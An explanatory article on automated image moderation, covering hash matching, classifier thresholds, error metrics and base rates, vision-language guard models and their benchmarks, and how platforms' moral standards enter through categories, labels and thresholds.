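# Automated Image Moderation with Vision-Language Models and the Moral Standards It Applies

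## What image moderation is and how its errors are counted

Image moderation means deciding what happens to the pictures people upload to an online service. The platform may leave a picture up, put it behind a warning, show it to fewer people or remove it. It bases the decision on its moderation policy, the written rules on what users may post, with definitions and exceptions. Some of those rules restate criminal law, but the European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal.

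Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items in three months of 2025, and Meta, which owns both services, removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). People could not review that much material by hand, so software does much of the sorting. Increasingly, that software is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text or a score, though older tools are still used alongside it. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, describes how moderation software developed from spam filters and keyword lists to the matching of known images, then to Facebook's use of AI against extremist posts around 2017 and a much wider use of AI in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the human workforce.

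### Matching against known images

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer campaign. The picture had a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes what happened to the post. It is a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against its removals. The case illustrates the usual sequence of moderation checks.

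Moderation software first checks whether an upload copies a known image. It converts the upload into a hash, a short string of numbers that serves as its fingerprint, and compares it with a stored list of hashes. The best-known system is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft (2009) announced together with the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The center's staff were then reviewing 250,000 images and videos of child abuse a week. PhotoDNA turns the picture grey, lays a grid over it and gives each small square a number for its shading. Microsoft says the hash can identify a known picture even after someone has altered it. An ordinary file checksum cannot do that, because changing one pixel changes the whole checksum.

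The hash does not record what a picture shows. PhotoDNA cannot identify a person or an object, as Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018) explains; it only compares an image with others that people have already found illegal. It misses a new photograph of abuse until somebody finds the photograph and adds it to the list.

So in hash matching, a person makes the moral judgement and software then repeats it. Meta uses the method well beyond child abuse. It keeps "banks" of hashes, each tied to a policy and to an action, which may be to delete the copy, cover it with a warning, or leave it up because a reviewer has already cleared it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon of policemen beating a man to a bank meant for criminal organisations, although Meta's procedure for that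 bank required two reviewers to agree. The software then removed copies across Facebook, including one that had been up for 16 months. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case.

Near-copies are a harder problem. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a false health headline. A screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top should count as a copy, but a version with two small words changed to make the headline true should not. All three pictures look almost the same to matching software, so matching loose enough to catch the screenshot also takes down the corrected version. Stricter matching avoids that error but misses the screenshot.

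### Scoring a new image

An image that matches nothing goes to a classifier. Engineers train the classifier on many examples that people have labelled, say as nudity or not nudity, until it can score new images. The categories are fixed at training, so a change in the rules usually requires new labels and retraining. At Meta, a separate system uses the classifier's prediction to decide whether to delete the post, reduce its reach or send it to a human reviewer.

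That second system can have several thresholds, each a score above which it takes a particular action. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate-speech classifiers that sent a post to a human reviewer at a lower score and removed it automatically only at a very high one.

The nudity classifier was right, in a narrow sense, about the Brazilian picture, which did show nipples. But Facebook's rules, which also applied on Instagram, allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness, and the words printed on the image showed that the exception applied. The automated system failed to recognise those words and removed the post. A nudity classifier of this kind detects whether an image contains nudity, but the policy forbids only some nudity, so the classifier can wrongly flag permitted medical photographs, pictures of breastfeeding and paintings.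 An image-only classifier also misses any context given in a caption, because the caption is not part of its input.

In July 2021 Meta introduced a modest fix that improved its detection of breast cancer terms in text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in one 30-day period in 2023 the change sent 2,500 posts to human review that the old system would have removed. Reviewers still had to decide whether those posts fell under the exception. A VLM can process the image, the words on it, the caption and the rule together, which is a large part of its appeal for moderation.

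### Action, review and appeal

Meta's *Taking action* sums up the possible outcomes as remove, reduce and inform. Reducing means showing a post to fewer people, which Meta often does when a post doesn't meet the standard for removal. Informing means adding a warning or some context. Meta may put graphic pictures that raise awareness of current events behind a warning screen for adults and hide them from users under 18. When Meta removes a post, it notifies the user and may add a strike that counts towards restrictions on the account.

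Human reviewers handle posts that the software misses or gives an uncertain score. Each reviewer works through a queue and can pass difficult posts to specialists. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as a typical case for human review, since it depends on how the people involved know each other.

Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) introduced appeals for posts removed as nudity, hate speech or graphic violence, and promised a review "always by a person", typically within 24 hours. By the time of the Brazilian case, the company had said that not all appeals would get human review. The user in that case appealed, but Facebook noticed its mistake only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. It restored the picture in December, after Pink October had ended. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, in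 the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, now requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to decide them solely by automated means.

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally under that law, according to the European Commission. This figure is not an error rate, because people who think a removal was fair mostly don't appeal, and many people with a good case don't either. Appeals against removals also don't reveal the violating images that the system missed.

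### Counting the errors

To flag an image is to mark it as violating, whatever action follows. A false positive is an acceptable image that the system flags, and a false negative is a violating image that it misses. Three measures build on these counts:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: correct flags ÷ all flags.
- Recall is the share of violations that the system finds: correct flags ÷ all violating images.
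- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower one, so a system cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything in sight.

Precision can be low even when a system's other error rates look good, as an invented example shows. A system checks 10,000 images, of which 1% violate the rules. It finds 90% of the violating images and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 violating images and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Only 90 of its 288 flags are correct, a precision of 31%, so more than two thirds of the flagged images break no rule.

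The F1 score is 0.46. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 99%. Kayyali warns that a platform that calls a classifier "99% accurate" could mean any of these measures.

The culprit is the base rate, the share of images that violate in the first place. Here is the same system, with the same 90% and 2%, on different sets of 10,000 images:

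| Share that violate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

A system can therefore look very good on a test set in which half the images violate the rules and still be a nuisance on a live platform. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but lets more violations through. If the system at a stricter setting finds only 60 of the 100 violating images and wrongly flags just 20 acceptable ones, precision rises to 75%, but 40 violating images stay up instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how bad it is to miss a violation compared with removing an acceptable image, and that differs between child abuse and swimwear.

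Real platforms report much better precision than 31%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures cover all kinds of posts and the work of both human reviewers and software, so they do not measure the precision of any single image classifier. The error rate also depends on the denominator. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one removal in ten was wrong, and that these wrong removals made up fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items users produced.

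Meta measures precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on. Two people may review each item, with a third to break a tie, according to Meta's *Precision*. Recall is harder to measure because the missed violations are mixed in with everything that stayed up. Adult nudity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Even at the higher rate, a labeller would have to review about 125,000 views to find 100 violations.

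### When the raters disagree

All of these measures need a right answer for each image, and the right answer comes from people. Researchers check how solid it is with inter-rater agreement, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance. The correction for chance is essential. Two raters who each flag 10% of images at random, without looking, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, removes this effect:

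κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Full agreement gives 1 and chance level gives 0, so the two random raters score nothing.

Correcting for chance agreement can change the result considerably. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which studied AI agents rather than images, two people used the same written policy to judge whether an agent had complied with it in 120 episodes. They agreed on 65%. After a meeting to align their criteria, they judged again and agreed on 74%, yet kappa was only 0.31. Both had become more likely to answer "compliant", so by the formula, chance alone would now have produced agreement on about 63%.

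Differences in how raters work can also change the statistics by themselves. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how people labelled the samples.

Some researchers now doubt that disagreement with a human label should count as an error. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, examined moderation decisions at Reddit, where both work. On a random sample of about 27,000 decisions, a model scored an F1 of only 46% against the human moderators. Yet when a second model checked each decision against the written rules, it rated 92% of them defensible, including about 80% of the supposed false negatives, which were posts that the moderators had removed and the first model would have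 left up. The result depends heavily on the second model, since a lenient one would produce similar numbers, and the posts were not specifically images. Still, the method distinguishes decisions that break a rule from those that interpret a vague rule differently than the moderator did, while F1 counts both as errors. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) objects similarly to majority votes, which can turn a legitimate split among raters into a single "correct" label. It proposes scoring models separately on the items where people agree and on those where they don't.

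Suppose three raters had labelled each image in the invented example, and that they had split two to one for "acceptable" on 60 of the 198 wrong flags. If a slightly stricter rater had replaced one of the two who chose "acceptable" in each case, those 60 would count as correct flags, and precision would rise from 31% to 52% with no change to the system. When raters disagree about an image, whether a flag counts as an error can depend on who the raters are.

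## How a vision-language model classifies an image

Many moderation models learn what to flag from images labelled by human raters, although other AI systems now do much of the labelling. Some models learn a fixed list of harms from these labels, while others are given the rules as text with each image. Both kinds classify images in much the same way.

### From pixels to a verdict

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches. *ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes the standard design, the Vision Transformer, which arranges the patches in a sequence and feeds them to an image encoder. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 × 14, gives 256 patches of 588 numbers each.

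The image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. At each layer of the encoder, a mechanism called attention updates every patch's vector with information from the other patches. A patch of bare skin therefore gets a different vector in a photo of a beach than in a photo of an operating theatre.

A language model also works on vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), but they usually have a different length. A projection layer converts the encoder's vectors to the right length:

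h = Wv + b

Here v is a patch's vector, and training sets the numbers in the matrix W and the vector b. If v has 1,024 numbers and the language model's vectors have 4,096, W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. Some models use two such layers, or merge neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence. The result is a sequence of vectors that the language model can process together with the vectors for words.

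The prompt supplies the text that the model processes with the image. ShieldGemma 2's prompt gives the model the role of a policy expert, quotes one safety policy and contains the question of whether the image violates it. The model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The prompt also instructs the model to keep to the policy's specific language without adding its own interpretation. Other systems also include the user's caption in the prompt.

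The language model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit, for how well it would continue the text. A chatbot picks a likely token, adds it and repeats. A moderation system can stop at the first step and compare just two logits, the one for "yes" and the one for "no". Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, which presents a guard model from the French company Mistral, give the formula:

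s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the logits are 2.1 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". Their exponentials are 8.17 and 1.82, so s = 8.17 ÷ 9.99 = 0.82. Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5, so the system flags the image. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12.1 and 10.6 would also give 0.82.

ShieldGemma 2 uses a variant with two adjustable constants, where LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token:

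s = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) ÷ (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Raising T above 1, or α above 0, pulls the score towards one half. With the same gap of 1.5 and α = 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.68. A platform with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the image at T = 1 and leave it up at T = 2, even though the model processed it identically.

The score of 0.82 is the weight the model gives one word relative to another. It can be read as an 82% chance that the image breaks the rules only if someone has calibrated the scores on images like those the platform receives.

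### Comparing an image with descriptions

An older design needs no language model to answer questions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures with captions from the web, so that a picture and its own caption get vectors (also called embeddings) that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align:

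cos(v, t) = (v · t) ÷ (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

To classify an image, a moderator writes several candidate descriptions. A function called softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(cos(v, tᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ is small, around 0.01, so small differences in similarity become large differences in share. Take an image with a similarity of 0.27 to "a medical photograph of a breast", 0.24 to "a pornographic photograph" and 0.20 to "a photograph of a beach". The shares are about 95%, 5% and 0.1%. The shares also depend on which descriptions the moderator wrote. Without the medical description, the share for "a pornographic photograph" would be about 98%.

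CLIP matched an established classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. For moderation, this meant that new rules needed only new descriptions, but the descriptions have to be simple. In the CVPR paper *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that CLIP-style models rely on coarse text embeddings and lack the knowledge and reasoning that subtle cases need. CLIP turns a rule such as "Nudity, except to raise awareness of breast cancer" into a single vector and scores how similar the image is to it, with no step for applying the exception.

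Developers have also trained small classifiers on CLIP's image vectors, including one trained on people's moral ratings of pictures. This usually improves accuracy on the chosen categories, but the set of categories is then fixed again.

### Guard models with a fixed taxonomy

A guard model is a VLM that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to label content as safe or unsafe under a taxonomy. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early guard model for images and set out nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. Each category has a guideline that lists what an image should not show and what it can show, so medical nudity, for example, may pass.

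The researchers took their first training images from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a research collection of pictures that people had rated on moral dimensions. Most of the relevant pictures showed violence or hate and almost none showed sex, so the researchers added images from Google and Bing until each category had at least 100. People labelled every image with a category and a rating. The dataset had 5,466 examples, which is very small by current standards.

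Some of these examples were "policy exceptions", for which the researchers took an unsafe image, stated in the prompt that its category was permitted, and changed the correct answer to "safe". Operators can adapt LlavaGuard in the same way, by exempting a category or moving an item from the forbidden list to the permitted one. But Piao and colleagues point out that operators can't add a category that the taxonomy lacks.

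LlavaGuard gives each image a rating, a category and a written rationale. The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8% on the researchers' own test set, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe images.

A model can pass the test of policy exceptions by calling every image safe, because every exception changes the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe". This makes the test weaker evidence than it looks. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard model of that year, found under 1% of the unsafe images, yet its combined score implies that it got nearly every exception right. LlavaGuard's figures imply that it got about 89% of the exceptions right, which is stronger evidence because it also caught 91% of the unsafe images.

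Meta designed the Llama Guard series to screen conversations with AI assistants, not social media posts. Llama Guard 4 (2025) is a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta cut down from a larger general model, Llama 4 Scout. Meta then fine-tuned it on text and images, building on the data used for earlier Llama Guard models. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with codes for the violated categories. An operator can exempt a category, but according to a comparison by Piao and colleagues, any structural change to the taxonomy requires retraining. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 applies its built-in taxonomy unless the user overrides the standard way of calling it.

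The model does badly on images alone. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, measured an F1 of 7% on UnsafeBench, a public collection of safe and unsafe pictures. Calvi and colleagues attribute such weak results to the model's focus on conversations, which seems fair. The score is a good reason not to use the model to moderate a photo-sharing site, though it doesn't show how well the model guards a chatbot.

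ShieldGemma 2, which Google released in 2025, covers only three harms: sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. Google built it from Gemma 3, a general VLM with 4 billion parameters. Google's software combined topics, places, social contexts and artistic styles into descriptions, and an image generator made about 10,000 training images for each harm from these descriptions. Google added 120,000 real web images whose captions a text classifier had marked as possibly harmful. A third batch came from prompts designed to make an earlier ShieldGemma give a different answer from a larger model.

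People labelled very little of the training data. Gemini 2 Flash, another Google model, produced the labels from the policy and a few worked examples, so ShieldGemma 2 learned to apply Google's rules as Gemini did. This method lets developers train a guard model on a new policy with little human labelling, but the guard also learns any slant in how Gemini applied the rules. Testing the guard against labels from Gemini would not reveal that slant.

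ShieldGemma 2 computes a separate yes-or-no score for each policy. On Google's own test images, it achieved an F1 of 89% for sexual content, 94% for danger and 85% for violence, against 80%, 91% and 57% for GPT-4o mini. Violations are far more common in these test sets than on a real platform. In the violence set, 32% of images violated the policy, and precision, the share of flagged images that were actual violations, was 80%. If the model flagged violating and non-violating images at the same rates on a platform where 1% of images violate the policy, precision would be about 8%. That estimate may be too low, because Google's test images may be harder to classify than everyday uploads.

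The ShieldGemma Team also used UnsafeBench, but first relabelled its images under Google's policies. Many "unsafe" images in the violence and danger categories became safe under the new labels. This left so few violations in those categories that the team replaced F1 with a measure of how rarely the models wrongly flagged acceptable images.

A user can write a different policy into ShieldGemma 2's prompt, but Google notes that it fine-tuned the model for only three policies.

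### Supplying the policy with each image

In policy-conditioned moderation, the rules are part of the model's input, so a platform can in principle change them by editing text. The systems described below differ mainly in whether and how their makers trained them to apply rules supplied this way.

VModA involves no training at all. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, wrap a sequence of checks around existing models:

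1. Software sharpens the image, extracts any text and finds regions that contain objects or people.
2. A VLM, with the rule in its prompt, judges the text, the whole image and an enlarged view of each region. The enlargements matter because a small symbol can disappear among the patches.
3. If nothing violates the rule, the VLM describes the objects, then what they are doing, then any metaphor or symbolism. It judges the image again after each description.
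4. A language model makes a final judgement from all the text.

General VLMs sometimes refuse to discuss explicit images. VModA samples ten answers to a question and has a language model combine them, ignoring refusals. VModA flags the image if any check finds a violation.

Using GPT-4o, VModA scored an F1 of 97% on pornography, compared with 95% for Microsoft's commercial service. The largest gain was on scenes of school bullying, where VModA correctly classified 95% of images, compared with 41% for the best commercial tool. But all 300 of those images counted as violations, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. VModA's design risks false positives. If eight independent checks each wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable images, together they would flag 15%. In practice the checks' errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the bullying test could not measure it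 because it included no acceptable images.

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a large scale. It searched a public set of 400 million web images for harmful ones and kept those that four VLMs all assigned to the same category. It paired each image with six kinds of question and answer, because training on a single repeated question tends to damage a model's other abilities. Training then ran in rounds. When the model made mistakes on images that the policy did not cover, GPT-4o revised the policy. Four models, including SafeVision itself, voted on which training images to keep, and SafeVision's vote gained weight with each round. The rules and labels therefore changed partly to fit the models.

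SafeVision returns either a category alone or a category with an explanation. To add a new category, the operator supplies a definition and a few text examples, with no images. On eight categories absent from training, including gambling and cults, the larger version performed about as well as general VLMs and much better than older guard models. A smaller version repeatedly chose its original categories instead of the new ones.

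SafeVision's accuracy was 92% on the researchers' main dataset, 8.6 percentage points above GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which other researchers had built, its lead was only 1.1 points. Its speed is perhaps the more reliable advantage. SafeVision takes 0.3 seconds per image, including an explanation, compared with 5 seconds for GPT-4o.

In their CVPR paper, Piao and colleagues tried to stop guard models from memorising a single policy. Their model, SafeGuard-VL, first learns to describe harm without judging it, using captions for about 100,000 internet images. A general VLM writes the captions, and a more permissive model adds the unpleasant details that the first tends to leave out. In the second stage, SafeGuard-VL receives LlavaGuard's training images, each with a policy, and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its verdict matches the label under that policy. This method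 adjusts the model's own answers instead of making it copy reference answers word for word. The model outputs a verdict with a justification that refers to the policy.

On UnsafeBench, the full model scored an F1 of 72%, against 42% for the untrained VLM it was built on. The researchers also built SafeEditBench, which applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The policies range from the loosest, which treats all the pictures as safe, to the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. On this benchmark, their best reported version scored 49.4% and the untrained VLM 48.7%, which is no real improvement. So the training greatly improved recognition of commonly accepted harms but did very little to help the model follow an unfamiliar rule. Ordinary fine-tuning could be far worse, since a model fine-tuned on the loosest policy called everything safe under all the others.

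Mistral's Shieldstral, from July 2026, reduces every task to one yes-or-no question. The input contains an instruction that sets how strict to be, the question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content to be judged. Mistral trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 54.1 million examples, of which 4.5 million included images. Many examples pair the same content with different questions. For instance, a picture of a weapon appears with a question about weapons, where the answer is yes, and with a question about nudity, where the answer is no. The model can't answer both correctly just by detecting that the picture is unsafe in some general way.

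To apply new rules, an operator rewrites the instruction and queries. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gives an example from the social network Bluesky. The researchers gave the model the full policy and ran it ten times per post, once for each harm label. A post was classified as safe if no score reached 0.5. Otherwise, it got the label with the highest score.

Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, ahead of 77.6% for the next-best model. It also scored 91.3% on a test of unfamiliar categories, but that test used only text, so it is not evidence that the model adapts to new rules about pictures. Calvi and colleagues list several other guards from large developers, and note which of them allow a change of policy at the time of use:

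| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Policy meant to be changed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Image and text | Label | No |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | Image | Score | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | OpenAI | Text | Reasoning and label | Yes |
| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | NVIDIA | Image and text | Label | Yes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Image and text | Score | Yes |

A model can accept a policy without following it. Song and colleagues tested this by giving models the same image under two policies that require opposite answers. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching picture while a family policy blocks it. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so one that always answers "safe" scores zero. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5, and a version of SafeGuard-VL trained with only the reinforcement-learning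 stage scored 4.0. This SafeGuard-VL version had a respectable F1 of 51% on the same benchmark. It often recognised risky content but seldom changed its answer when the policy changed.

General models did better, with GPT-5.4 scoring 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6, and newer ones may do better still. The researchers' own 7-billion-parameter model, PolicyShiftGuard, scored 72.1. They had trained it on such pairs, penalizing it whenever its "unsafe" score was not clearly higher under the blocking policy than under the permitting one. Training on contrasting rules evidently helps, but the model did noticeably worse on new kinds of policy. Its F1 was 87% on the kinds it had trained on and 67% on new ones, where Gemini reached 74%.

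### When only the combination is harmful

A picture of mourners is harmless, and so is a caption about telling jokes. Together they can be cruel. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, study this kind of harm, in which the image and the text would each pass on their own. They distinguish five ways in which it arises:

- The picture changes what a word refers to, as when "odd clothing" appears beside ethnic dress.
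- The setting makes an ordinary act offensive, as with the jokes at a funeral.
- A symbol carries the insult, such as a clown that stands for a group of people.
- The pair implies an intention. "Follow someone" beside a shadowy figure suggests stalking.
- The harm depends on cultural knowledge. Chrysanthemums at a wedding are offensive where people associate them with mourning.

The researchers assembled 2,100 such pairs. For most of them, GPT-4o split a harmful scenario into an innocent text and an innocent image description, an image generator drew the picture, and people checked the result. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter VLM to examine the text and image separately, consider them together and compare the result with written guidelines.

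The resulting model, ShieldVLM, correctly classified 89% of a set of image-and-text statements, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, classified 77% correctly. OpenAI's moderation service got 50% right because it labeled almost everything safe, but it got 81% right when the harm was explicit.

ShieldVLM's lead may come partly from how the researchers built the data. The safe statements in its training set were captions of photographs from a standard collection, while most of the harmful ones were paired with computer-generated images. A model could score well partly by telling photographs from generated images. Cui and colleagues suspect that ShieldVLM learned some superficial patterns, since it did almost as well on these pairs when they trained it to give the verdict without reasoning.

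### What written reasons add

A written reason gives a human reviewer something to check. If a model removes the Pink October post and explains that it shows "nudity with no medical purpose", the reviewer can see at once that the model missed the words on the picture, which a score of 0.82 would not reveal.

Reasoning before the verdict can also improve the verdict, though not reliably. On explicit harms from datasets it wasn't trained on, ShieldVLM was right 89% of the time when it reasoned first, 84% when it gave only a verdict, and 82% when it gave the verdict before the reason. Song and colleagues found the opposite for PolicyShiftGuard, whose average F1 was 77% when it gave only a verdict and 65% with written reasoning. The two versions were trained by different methods in the final stage, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap was already there after the first stage. Reasoning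 also takes longer. Qwen3.5-35B, a general model in the same study, took 0.12 seconds per image without reasoning and 13 seconds with it, although reasoning raised its score on the paired policies from 19 to 30.

The reason a model gives for a verdict may not be what produced it, whether or not giving reasons improves accuracy. A language model generates its output in order, and each part can depend only on the input and the output before it. LlavaGuard's output format puts the rating first and the rationale last, so the rationale cannot have influenced the rating.

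The training encourages this sort of after-the-fact justification. To produce example rationales for training LlavaGuard, Helff and colleagues gave a model the correct rating and category and had it explain them. Cui and colleagues did much the same with GPT-4o to train their guard. SafeVision's later training weights errors in the verdict more heavily than errors in the explanation, which also allows the explanation to diverge from the verdict.

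If the model writes its reason before its verdict, the reason can influence the verdict, because the model computes each new token from both the image and the text so far. The verdict may still depend on skin tone or a background that is missing from the reason.

Human raters agreed with 81% of LlavaGuard's rationales. This shows that the rationales were plausible accounts of the pictures, but it is little evidence of how the model reached its verdicts. A better check is to change the feature that a rationale cites and run the model again. If the rationale for flagging a photograph is that it shows a gun, replacing the gun with a camera should reverse the verdict. Piao and colleagues made such edited pairs for SafeEditBench, but used them to score verdicts, not to test explanations.

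## Where moral standards enter, and whose they are

Suppose a woman dances bare-breasted at an Indigenous ceremony, as is customary there, and her cousin posts a photograph with a caption naming the ceremony. Other people have already made most of the moral judgements that decide whether the photograph stays up. They have chosen which harms to look for, written the definitions and exceptions, labelled the training examples and set the threshold. If the platform uses a VLM, its base model has also learned associations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from material collected mostly from the web.

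### Which harms are on the list

A system with no category for nudity won't flag the photograph as nudity. A platform takes a moral position when it lists nudity but not blasphemy, or blasphemy but not nudity.

Legislators put some of the harms on the list. David Kaye surveyed such laws as the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur* to the Human Rights Council (Kaye, 2018) notes that states regularly require companies to remove images of child sexual abuse. Some states also press them to remove material that is blasphemous, critical of the government or "false". Companies usually block content only in the countries where it is illegal, but Tencent, which owns the Chinese app WeChat, held Chinese citizens to restrictions modelled on Chinese law wherever they were.

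Company staff add the rest of the standards, and these matter more in practice because platforms make nearly all their decisions under their own terms. According to Kaye, these staff are typically lawyers, policy and product managers, and senior executives. Their rules vary with the company's revenue, business model, brand and tolerance for risk. Most companies did not explicitly base their rules on any body of law.

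### Definitions and exceptions

Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy forbids photographs that show "visible female nipples", with exceptions. Pictures of breastfeeding and protest may stay up. Medical pictures get a warning label. Adults may also see nudity in paintings and sculptures, and in photographs of famine, genocide or war crimes, if it carries a label.

The policy has no exception for ceremonies, so the cousin's photograph breaks the rule. A painting of the same dance could stay up for adults, as could a photograph of the same woman starving in a famine. The policy also has no rule against a man dancing bare-chested beside her.

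Meta has an exception that might allow the photograph, but it is in confidential guidelines. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), a ruling on real posts of this kind, describes the guidelines as allowing such nudity where it is customary and socially acceptable. Only Meta's policy teams can apply them, after someone has escalated the post, and Meta does not instruct ordinary reviewers to escalate such posts. The Board asked Meta to publish the exception. Meta's *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) gives the company's response as "assessing feasibility", and the public policy still doesn't list the exception.

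Commercial interests also affect how platforms define indecency. Meta's advertising policy bars some nudity that ordinary posts may show, citing the varying cultural sensitivities of the people who see ads. This policy applies to advertisers, so it does not show that they dictate the rules for everyone else. Advertisers influence the rules for ordinary posts less directly, because a platform that upsets them loses revenue. App stores also have some influence, because a platform they refuse to carry loses many of its users.

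### Labels

Labellers turn the definition into examples. In *Bending the Rules*, a legal study of Facebook's hate-speech policy, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) point out that people kept much of the discretion over older classifiers because they created the training data. If labellers mark every picture of bare breasts as "nudity", the classifier can't learn from those labels that ceremonial dress and body paint are relevant. Labellers who don't know the ceremony are unlikely to record the distinction, even if the policy makes one. Kaye warned that automation built on the understandings of a company's home country risks serious discrimination against users elsewhere.

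When a larger model does the labelling, as Gemini did for ShieldGemma 2, much of this discretion passes to that model's developer. Companies also decide which groups' speech to collect labels for. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI LLMs in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) reports comments on moderation in the Middle East by Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital-rights group. She said during a panel that there had been classifiers for hate speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

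### The threshold

The right threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an image violates the rule, which a calibrated score gives. Let C_FP measure how bad a wrongful removal is and C_FN how bad a missed violation is, with correct decisions counted as zero.

Removing the image is a mistake only if the image is acceptable, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the image up is a mistake only if it violates the rule, which gives an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is better when

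(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN). The system should therefore flag the image when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed harm, it is 0.8. Shieldstral's default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

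Suppose Meta's rule did include an exception for ceremonies, and a model gave the cousin's photograph a probability of 0.4 of falling outside it. If a system assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly removing a picture and 4 to wrongly leaving one up, removal has an expected loss of 0.6 and leaving the picture up 1.6, so the system flags it. A second system that uses the same probability but reverses the losses gets 2.4 and 0.4, and leaves the picture up.

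A warning screen adds a third option. If either error has a loss of 4 and a warning has a loss of 1 whether or not the image violates the rule, a warning has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability of a violation, is between 0.25 and 0.75.

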